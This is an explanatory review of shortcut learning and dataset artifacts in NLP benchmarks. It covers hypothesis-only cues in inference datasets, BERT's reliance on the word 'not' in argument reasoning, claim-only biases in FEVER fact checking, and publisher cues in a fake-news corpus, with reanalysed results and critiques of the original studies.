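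SPR is a different case. Its hypotheses state properties of people and things in an event. The classifier scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model given both sentences. It correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient and rejected the same statement about a "campaign". These judgments rely on knowledge about the world, which a good reader also has. Poliak and colleagues do not consider using this knowledge strictly wrong, but such items do not test whether a model can draw a conclusion from a premise.

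### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write their datasets, which is cheaper than hiring people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

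They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers from BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and tested each on all four sets.

| Trained on hypotheses by | SNLI workers | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

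Classifiers could guess the label from the hypothesis alone far more often when a model had written it, scoring 86% to 96%, against 72% for human-written hypotheses. The classifier trained on human hypotheses even did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same cues as the workers' hypotheses, but more consistently.

GPT-4's writing was also very repetitive. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool." The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the training set it wrote, and by the paper's word counts about a third of its contradictions mentioned swimming. The workers' favourite word, "sleeping", appeared in about 3% of theirs. The fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025),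 reports that a classifier limited to ten words scored above 60% on each model-written set but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

Some cue words came from the instructions, including "There" for entailment, "catch" for neutral and "couch" for contradiction. Language models are known to copy features of their prompts, and although people may be less suggestible, these words support the suspicion that a single example can shape a whole dataset.

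These models were from 2023, and nobody had told them to avoid cues. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) took much more care with a dataset about Southeast Asian culture. They told GPT-5.2 to keep the three hypotheses for each premise within four words of each other in length and not to form contradictions by simple negation. They also banned words like "might" from neutral hypotheses. Then they discarded or rewrote every pair that a simple word-based classifier or an existing inference model got right. Only 492 of 23,712 candidates passed the first round.

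Without the premise, two versions of the language model Gemma had F1 scores between 21 and 29 on the finished dataset. F1 combines how completely and how precisely a model finds each label, and random guessing would score about 33. Chomphooyod and colleagues took this as evidence that the dataset was robust against simple artifacts. However, Gemma had not trained on these hypotheses, so it could not have learned cues peculiar to them. A model that mostly answers "neutral" without a premise should also score low, since giving one label every time would score about 17 on a balanced set.

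The researchers checked hypothesis length and found that it was a cue to the label. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses as entailed and the shortest as neutral scored 54 on the harder part of the dataset, up from 51 before any filtering. The researchers attribute the rise to the large share of entailments in that part. In SNLI, by contrast, the entailed hypotheses were the short ones.

*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that classifiers perform much worse without the first sentence and concludes that its data have no hypothesis-only artifacts. But the classifiers were trained on a different collection of scientific sentence pairs, so the test could reveal only cues that the two collections share.

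### Current models on old and new pairs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, asked whether large language models still benefit from the old cues. They trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MultiNLI. It scored only 42% to 43% on the three parts of ANLI, a dataset for which people had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models.

They then removed all the nouns from both sentences and measured how much of each model's performance survived, as a share of its lead over chance:

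R = 100 · (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels keeps about 65% of its lead over chance. Damaged sentences also push models toward giving the same answer every time, which the researchers corrected for where possible. The seven language models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their lead on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

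Memorisation could also explain why models do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs, since the dataset has been online for years. The OLMo models' training data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a version of it for the test sentences. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and 72% of those in the first part of ANLI, yet the models did badly on that part of ANLI when the nouns were removed. Damage lowered accuracy at least as much on pairs whose premise was found as on the others.

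The Easy/Hard split gave mixed results on MultiNLI. Qwen3.8 and two OLMo models lost less performance on Easy pairs than on Hard ones when the nouns were removed. They lost more on Easy pairs than on Hard ones when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed cue words like "not" and "never". GPT-4o lost more on Easy pairs when the nouns were removed, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference between Easy and Hard pairs.

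The clearest evidence comes from new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote 168 of the hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-avoiding pairs (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept less of it on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the cue-avoiding pairs (62% to 74%). The cue-avoiding hypotheses are also longer, and a single volunteer checked most of the labels. But length alone would not easily explain why the advantage reversed when the cue words were removed.

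The models did not need the cues to do well on intact sentences. On the cue-free pairs, all eight scored between 93% and 98%.

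## Argument reasoning: BERT and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, reported that the language model BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension on which people averaged about 80%. They argued that the score was not evidence of comprehension, because BERT had learned which words tend to appear in right answers, above all "not". On a rearranged version of the test, BERT did no better than chance. This finding prompted Heinzerling's essay in The Gradient.

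### Choosing the missing premise

People usually leave part of an argument unsaid. Someone who says "It is raining, so take an umbrella" takes for granted that it is bad to get wet. A connecting assumption of this kind is called a warrant. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, turned the idea into a test. A model receives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose between these two warrants:

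- Warrant 1: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- Warrant 2: All other search engines redirect to Google.

Warrant 1 is correct. If warrant 2 were true, people who chose another search engine would end up at Google anyway, and the reason would support the opposite claim. In every item, the wrong warrant, called the alternative, links the same reason to the negated claim.

The arguments came from readers' comments on the debate pages of the New York Times. Crowd workers wrote the alternative warrant first, then changed it as little as possible to get the correct one. The easiest small change that reverses a sentence is to add "not", and Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, trace the cue to workers doing this. Habernal and colleagues suspected that the editing had also made the correct warrants slightly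 less fluent. One of their baselines ignored the claim and the reason and chose whichever warrant a language model rated as less probable. It was right 61.7% of the time on the development set but only 50.0% on the test set.

The dataset has 1,970 items, divided by year into 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing. To measure human performance, Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people ten test questions each. The participants averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The 79.8% figure covers all the participants, although Niven and Kao call it the score of untrained people.

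In a 2018 competition with 21 systems, the winner scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%. Niven and Kao then trained the large version of BERT 20 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values and the order of the examples. The best run scored 77.0% and the median run 71.2%, while five runs failed to learn the task. The famous comparison therefore uses the best of BERT's 20 runs and the average person's score.

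### How much "not" gives away

Niven and Kao define three measures for a cue, which can be a single word or a pair of neighbouring words:

- Applicability (α) is the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue.
- Productivity (π) is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct.
- Coverage (ξ) is applicability divided by the total number of items, α/n.

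The Google item counts towards the applicability of "not" because only one of its warrants contains the word, and it raises the productivity because that warrant is correct. Another item lowers the productivity because "not" appears only in the incorrect warrant. Its claim is that marijuana is not a gateway drug, and the reason is that milk isn't one either, although most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana" and the alternative is "milk is not marijuana".

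Over the whole dataset, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. The simplest way to use it is to choose the warrant with "not" when only one has it, and otherwise to guess. The expected accuracy is

ξ · π + (1 − ξ) · 0.5 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. The same calculation for each part of the data gives the last column of this table.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
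|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

"Not" is a strong cue in the training set but almost worthless in the test set, where BERT scored 77%, so the word cannot explain that score by itself. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", though most of the single words were less productive overall than "not". They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did on the items that models found easy. They took this as a sign that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations. It could equally mean that BERT was doing some of the intended reasoning, so they needed a more direct test.

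### Adding up the best runs

They first trained BERT on only part of the input, using the warrants alone and then the warrants with either the reason or the claim. They again ran each version 20 times.

| Input | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

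Given only the warrants, with no argument to complete, BERT had a median score less than four points below its median on the full input. Classifiers had similarly guessed inference labels from the hypothesis alone.

Niven and Kao went further and claimed that cues account for BERT's entire performance. BERT's best score was 71% when it saw only the warrants. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. They added these gains to the 71% to get 77%, BERT's best score on the full input.

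This sum is weak evidence. The four figures come from different models, and no single run made all of these gains. The two gains also need not add up, since the reason and the claim may have helped on the same questions. Two points on this test set amount to only nine questions. The medians suggest the opposite, since BERT typically did worse with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone. In the typical run, adding the claim removed most of the advantage over guessing and left almost none.

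The scores of the best runs are also unstable. The page for the experiment's code, *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), reports a rerun after the researchers fixed a bug in how they set the random seeds. The best score for the smaller version of BERT rose by 4 points, from 68.5% to 72.5%, which is as large as the biggest gain in the sum.

Even if the reason did improve accuracy, the gain could come from reasoning rather than a spurious cue. Habernal and colleagues kept only reasons that workers thought implied the original claim, so someone who reads "People can choose not to use Google" can guess that the missing claim defends Google and use that guess to choose the right warrant.

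### The mirrored dataset

Niven and Kao's second experiment avoids most of these problems. Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, every item can be turned into a new one:

1. Negate the claim, so that "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly".
2. Keep the reason and both warrants exactly as they are.
3. Mark the former alternative, "All other search engines redirect to Google", as the correct warrant.
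4. Put the new item in the dataset next to the original.

The test set doubles from 444 items to 888, and every warrant is now correct once and wrong once. The productivity of "not", or of any other word in the warrants, becomes exactly 0.5. Both items of a pair have the same warrants and the same reason, so a classifier that sees only the warrants, or only the warrants and the reason, gives the same answer to both and gets one right. The scores of about 50% that Niven and Kao report for these two partial inputs therefore follow from the design and are not evidence about BERT.

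BERT's score on the full input is the informative one, because that input contained everything it needed. Its best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer on a share s of the items and relies on the warrants' wording for the rest. Its expected score on the mirrored set is then s + (1 − s)/2. By this estimate, BERT's best run solved about 7% of the items by reasoning and its median run about 1%.

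Half of the mirrored test set consists of the original items. If BERT still got about 71% of those right, it must have got only about 30% of the negated ones right, which means it usually kept the same warrant when the claim was reversed. A model that doesn't distinguish between Google being a harmful monopoly and not being one has not understood the argument in any useful sense, even if it followed part of it but overlooked the negation in the claim.

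The training data limits what the result shows. Niven and Kao had to correct their paper to say that they trained BERT only on the original claims and used the negated claims only in development and testing. According to a footnote in the corrected paper, BERT scored above chance on the mirrored test set when it was also trained on negated claims. Niven and Kao attribute this to other cues, which link words in the claim to words in the warrants, and they left the details to a later paper.

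The Google item shows how such a cue can still work after mirroring. One possible rule is to choose the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant if it doesn't. This rule gives the right answer for both the original claim and the negated one. Mirroring balances each warrant's words across the two labels, but not combinations of words in the claim and the warrant.

Training only on original claims made these combinations less useful, because they were distributed differently in the test set. It also left BERT without examples of how reversing a claim changes the answer. In 2018, Habernal and colleagues had instead added negated claims to the training set but not to the test set, and their simpler models did no better than guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their experiment supports this for BERT trained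 on 1,210 examples full of misleading cues, but it doesn't rule out that BERT, or a similar model, could learn the task from better data.

### Later scores

The systems from the 2018 competition fared no better than BERT. When Rodrigues and colleagues reran six of them, the systems scored between 46.6% and 55.5% on the mirrored data. The winner scored 71.4% on the original data in the rerun, but 50.0% on the mirrored data. It had first been trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, inference datasets in which many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

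In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested models that had no training on the task. For each of the two warrants, they joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into a single text. They then chose the text whose words the model gave a higher probability on average.

| Model, without training on the task | Original data | Mirrored data |
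|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 47.7% | 51.7% |
| XLNet Large | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 54.3% | 59.9% |

BERT was near chance on both versions. This fits Niven and Kao's explanation, since a model that has not been trained on the dataset cannot have learned its cues. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on much more text, did somewhat better than chance on the mirrored data.

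RoBERTa did far better with training. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) reports that it averaged 81.5% over five runs on the mirrored dataset. That score requires getting both items right in at least 63% of the pairs, so RoBERTa must often have changed its answer when the claim changed. T5 Large averaged 74.3%, while GPT-2 Medium scored only 54.0%.

Branco and colleagues nevertheless suspect shortcuts. In their partial-input test, RoBERTa scored 83.1% with the full input and 78.5% without the reason. Without the claim it scored 50.0%, as the design of the dataset guarantees. They searched for cue words with Niven and Kao's measures and found none strong enough to explain the scores. They also found no overlap between the test items and the models' original training text, which makes memorisation unlikely. They therefore suspect a more complicated shortcut, and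 the combinations of claim and warrant in Niven and Kao's footnote would fit that explanation.

Choosing the right warrant without seeing the reason does not rule out some understanding of the argument. A person who sees only the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the two warrants can tell that redirecting every search engine to Google would support the claim. RoBERTa may have made the same kind of judgement, which requires understanding how the claim and warrant relate, but not the whole argument.

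Branco and colleagues' other tests give evidence for both readings. When a program replaced words in the test items with near-synonyms chosen to mislead RoBERTa, the model's accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.6%. But a RoBERTa model trained only on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, scored 62.7% on the mirrored arguments. It had never trained on these arguments, so it could not have learned to beat chance from cues in their training set.

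The available scores for large language models are on the original test set. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) gave several models the task as a written instruction, without training them on it. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 0.865, which rose to 0.908 with four solved examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.850 to 0.876. Because the task has only two labels, F1 should be close to accuracy, which would put Llama with examples near the 90.9% accuracy of people with extensive training in reasoning.

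Asking the models to think step by step lowered Llama's score to 0.549 and Qwen's to 0.673, but much of this drop had little to do with how well they reasoned about arguments. Llama sometimes didn't follow the required answer format. Qwen ran out of space before giving an answer on about 78% of the argument-reasoning items in the benchmark, and the researchers gave those items random labels.

The 2019 conclusion about BERT does not apply to these models. BERT learned its cues from the task's training set, whereas Llama and Qwen saw at most four examples in the prompt. Choosing the warrant with "not" would have given them only about 52% on the test set anyway. They may have had other help. The items have been public since 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data. A model can also sometimes choose the warrant that is true in the real world without considering the argument, which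 would work for the Google item but not for the one about milk and marijuana. The mirrored test set would rule out this real-world shortcut, because the same warrant is right for one claim and wrong for its negation, but no recent large language model appears to have a published score on it.

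## Fact checking and fake news: verdicts without evidence

A model can sometimes pick the right warrant for an argument from its knowledge of how search engines work, and this kind of knowledge is much harder to rule out in fact checking. A fact-checking system receives a claim with some evidence and has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. If it gives the right verdict without the evidence, it may have used a cue in the claim's wording or a fact learned during earlier training. Either way, it has not checked the claim against evidence, but a stored fact still helps when the claim is reworded, while a wording cue may not.

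### Judging claims without Wikipedia

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, pairs short claims with passages from Wikipedia. Its labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info". Annotators made false claims by altering existing ones. One false claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, which the passage refutes by describing Telemundo as a Spanish-language network.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, against a majority baseline of 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system with access to the evidence, did only about 8 points better. Later models made better use of the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, scored 88.9% with the evidence but 61.5% without it, about the same as BERT.

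To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) · log [ p(label | phrase) / p(label) ]

The logarithm is the same PMI that Gururangan and colleagues used for inference data. Multiplying it by how often the phrase and label occur together keeps rare phrases from topping the list. For the "refutes" label, most of the top ten two-word phrases were negations or near-negations.

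| Phrase in the claim | Share labelled "refutes", training set | Share labelled "refutes", development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

These shares are high, since only about a fifth of FEVER's claims are false, according to *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers also checked datasets for keyword shortcuts by training a classifier on the 40 most frequent words in each, and FEVER passed. But they had first removed stop words, very common words such as "the". Standard stop-word lists include "not", so the check could easily miss FEVER's main cue.

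Schuster and colleagues use the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" to show why a verdict needs evidence. The claim was true until Simona Halep won the tournament in July 2019. A classifier that associates "failed to" with false claims would have rejected it both before and after her win.

The researchers also considered whether claim-only models succeed because they know facts about the world. They trained two versions of InferSent, an older sentence classifier, on the claims. One started with word vectors learned from a large collection of text, which carry some knowledge about the world, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random vectors and scored 54.1%. The first beat the majority baseline by 24 points and the second by 21, so general knowledge contributed little. This result is less informative about BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and could have learned many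 of the facts there.

### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the claim alone does not help predict the verdict. For each original claim-evidence pair, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that had the same relation as the original pair but stated a contrary fact. They also paired each claim with the other's evidence, which gave four pairs in all.

| Claim | Evidence describes Roth as | Label |
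|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | English (original) | supports |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | American (invented) | supports |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | American (invented) | refutes |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | English (original) | refutes |

Every claim now appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. Niven and Kao's mirrored dataset balanced the warrants in a similar way, but this one balances both parts of the input. The researchers expanded 239 pairs that NSMN had classified correctly into 956. Two people checked 285 of these and agreed with the labels in 94% of cases.

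The models were trained on ordinary FEVER data. The table compares their accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted claims with their accuracy on the generated pairs.

| Model | FEVER development set | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

NSMN labelled all the original pairs correctly. If the generated pairs are the three new ones in each group of four, it would get only one in three right by ignoring the evidence. It would give the original claim the same label when the evidence changed, and be wrong. It would also give the new claim the same label in both of its pairs, and be right once. The models may therefore have used the evidence more than a comparison with the 50% expected from guessing suggests.

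We can estimate the share of pairs on which NSMN used the evidence correctly, s, in the same way as for BERT on the mirrored arguments. Solving s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.587 gives s of about 38%, so NSMN used the evidence in a substantial minority of cases but often relied on the claim alone.

Cues may not be the only reason for the drop. Half of the evidence in the full set is invented, and some of it contradicts well-known facts. A model that has learned from Wikipedia that Tim Roth is English may reject the claim that he is American, even when the evidence supports it. This is still an error, because the task requires the model to follow the evidence, but it is a different error from relying on the cue "did not".

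The set remained difficult for later models. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports scores of about 55% for an ordinary BERT and 66% for the best of several training methods meant to reduce reliance on cues. The same models scored about 85% on FEVER's own development set.

### Evidence without the claim

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, also ran the opposite test, keeping the evidence and removing the claim. They used 13,581 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with six labels from "pants on fire!" to "true", and 5,069 from Snopes, with five labels. The evidence for each claim was the text snippets from its top ten Google results, excluding the site the claim came from.

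They calculated an F1 score for each label. For the label "false", precision P is the share of the claims the model calls false that really have that label. Recall R is the share of all the claims labelled "false" that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

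| Macro F1 | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact: random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| PolitiFact: LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| PolitiFact: BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes: random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Snopes: LSTM | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Snopes: BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

On each dataset, the highest-scoring model was BERT given only the evidence. Adding the claim lowered its score on PolitiFact from 0.359 to 0.292. BERT could have matched the higher score by using only the evidence, so the drop must come from how it learned. When Hansen and colleagues removed the evidence snippets one at a time, the score of the BERT model with both inputs hardly changed, so it seems to have relied on the claim rather than the more useful evidence.

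All these scores are low. Random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.17 on PolitiFact. On Snopes, where 64.3% of the claims are labelled "false", the most accurate model was right 55.6% of the time. Always answering "false" would have been more accurate. The PolitiFact results are therefore more useful. They show that search results contain information about the verdict, but also that these models learned little of the task from any input.

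Hansen and colleagues explain why a verdict cannot depend on the evidence alone. Searching for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same results, and a model that uses only those results would have to give both claims the same verdict.

The search results probably reveal the verdict because people have already checked these claims. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, discuss the false claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Before anyone investigated the claim, there would have been no document refuting it. Once fact-checkers publish an article, a search finds the refutation. Hansen and colleagues excluded each claim's source site, but other sites may have reported the same verdict. Glockner and colleagues found that models trained on PolitiFact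 and Snopes claims rely on such leaked evidence.

They also examined how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. Only 20 of the refutations used evidence that contradicted the claim by itself. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to trace where the claim came from, for example to a satirical article or a misread tax law. A model that depends on leaked verdicts would have none to use for a new claim, which is when people most need a fact-checker.

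Leaks may not be the whole explanation. A follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), concludes that models respond to features of the evidence that are typical of fake news. The claims also contain cues. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the claim and its accompanying text on two collections of real-world claims.

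### What large language models already know

Large language models can judge many claims without training on a fact-checking dataset. Thibault and colleagues gave FEVER's test claims to GPT-4, which had an F1 score of 89.2% without a web search and 88.6% with one. GPT-4 was not trained for this experiment, so it had no obvious opportunity to learn which phrases FEVER's annotators preferred. Its score more likely reflects facts learned in training, since FEVER's claims concern subjects with Wikipedia articles. Its training data may also have included some of the test items, which had been online for years.

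In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to judge claims without evidence as useful in its own right. They tested models on nine datasets. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher score for falsehood than a randomly chosen true one. Chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0% from the claim alone. Three much smaller models averaged 72.0% without search results and 77.5% with them.

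If a model relies on stored facts, it should do better on well-known subjects than on obscure ones, whereas a wording cue should work about equally well on both. Vazhentsev and colleagues sorted one dataset by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. A method that scored claims by how probable the model found their wording failed on the least-viewed subjects and improved with popularity, as expected if the model relies on stored facts. But asking the model for a verdict worked best, relative to the other methods, on the rarest subjects. The effect of popularity therefore does not clearly show whether a model relies on stored facts or wording cues.

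*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for stored knowledge more directly. The researchers collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had published between October and December 2025. They asked six language models to write a fact-checking article on each claim from memory, then measured how closely the facts in it matched those in the professional article. A classifier that had only learned to treat "did not" as a sign of a false claim could not produce those facts.

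The share of claims for which the model's article passed the researchers' threshold on all three measures of similarity ranged from 17.1% (GPT-5.2) to 29.3% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B). Some of the claims concerned old events. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which was essentially true of Scarborough in 2022. Others were new but could be settled with old facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced that he would run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006, and senators must be at least 30.

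When the researchers let the models search the web, all six scored higher on the claims they apparently knew about than on the rest. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, at 11.3 points of macro F1, but the gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Stored knowledge can therefore raise a score even when the model has access to evidence. But similarity between articles is an imperfect measure of knowledge. On a sample of 180 claims, two of the three similarity measures agreed with human judges 76% and 82% of the time. Qwen's cut-off date is also unknown, so it may have been trained on some articles from late 2025.

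A language model's stored knowledge is not always enough to reach a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims when it relied only on its own knowledge. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave models from 2024 and early 2025 thousands of PolitiFact claims and the speakers' names. Without reasoning modes or web search, the models had macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's six-point scale. BERT had scored 0.282 on PolitiFact after training on claims alone. The samples and settings differ, but much larger models with far more knowledge did not clearly do better than a small classifier trained on the dataset. Knowing the facts may not be enough to predict whether PolitiFact's journalists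 would call a claim "half true" or "mostly true".

With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. The summaries ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search returned the right summary among its top three results 96% of the time. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reach the right label when they have good information. But a model could score highly by finding the matching summary and copying the label, so the score is a poor measure of how well the model weighs evidence.

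A model that knew very few facts would help to separate the effect of knowledge from that of cues in a claim's wording. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. One with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8% of questions correctly on a factual recall test, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary version. If such a model judged claims well without evidence, it would most likely be relying on their wording.

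### Real and fake news from different publishers

Some systems judge whole news articles without consulting outside evidence. A popular dataset for training them is the ISOT corpus, which the data-sharing site Kaggle distributes as "Fake and Real News". It has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. Researchers routinely report F1 scores above 0.98 on it.

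Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a classifier could score a perfect 1.000 from each article's subject field alone. The field is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values for fake ones, so each value corresponds to only one label.

The text contains a similar clue. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, often in an opening line that gives the city and "(Reuters)". The corpus also contains many duplicates, so in a random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

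Verma trained a simple classifier on the titles and bodies of the articles, without the subject field. The classifier gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then adds up the weights. Its F1 was 0.9935 with the agency's name and the duplicates in the data, and removing both lowered it only to 0.9814.

The score stayed high because the two groups of articles differ in many small ways. Words such as "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox" counted as evidence for a real article, while "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images" counted as evidence for a fake one. These words reflect how a news agency and a website prepare their articles. When Verma deleted the 100 single words with the strongest weights, F1 fell to 0.960. With 1,000 words deleted, it was still 0.926. No single word mattered much, as with the hypotheses in SNLI.

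The classifier also reached an F1 of 0.933 with only 543 training articles. Thibault and colleagues used even less of the text, only the 40 most frequent words after removing stop words, and their classifier had a macro F1 of 0.918. Publication dates alone gave 0.877, because the real and fake articles are spread differently over time.

As with the pictures of stars and moons, the scores alone cannot show which rule a classifier has learned. No publisher appears under both labels, so a classifier that recognises Reuters gives the same answers on the corpus as one that recognises true reporting.

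### New topics, later dates and a different dataset

Verma next trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The real articles were about politics in the training set and world news in the test set. The fake articles also came from different subject categories in the two sets. Verma tested both DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a word-based classifier that had done best among the simple models.

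This split also lowered the share of fake articles in the test set from 46.1% to 11.9%. When fake articles are rare, wrongly labeling even a small proportion of the real articles as fake lowers precision and therefore F1. To remove this effect, Verma repeatedly dropped real articles at random until 46.1% of the test articles were fake again.

Another measure, average precision, does not depend on the classifier's cutoff between real and fake. It is the mean of the precision at each fake article when the articles are ranked by the classifier's scores, from most to least likely to be fake.

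| Test | Model | F1 | F1 with 46.1% fake | Average precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | word-based | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| New topics | word-based | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
| New topics | DistilBERT | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
| Later dates | word-based | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
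| Later dates | DistilBERT | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

On new topics, the word-based classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points. Restoring the share of fake articles recovered 13.6 of those points, so about three-quarters of the fall came from the change in that share.

The classifier did get worse at ranking fake articles above real ones, but the 5.2-point fall in average precision, which Verma attributes entirely to this, probably overstates the loss. Average precision also depends on the share of fake articles, which fell from 46.1% to 11.9%, and a random ranking scores about the same as that share. ROC-AUC does not depend on the share, and it fell by only 1.2 points. The scarcity of fake articles is not the whole reason for the fall in average precision, though, because average precision stayed at 0.9964 in the test on later articles, where only 11.3% were fake.

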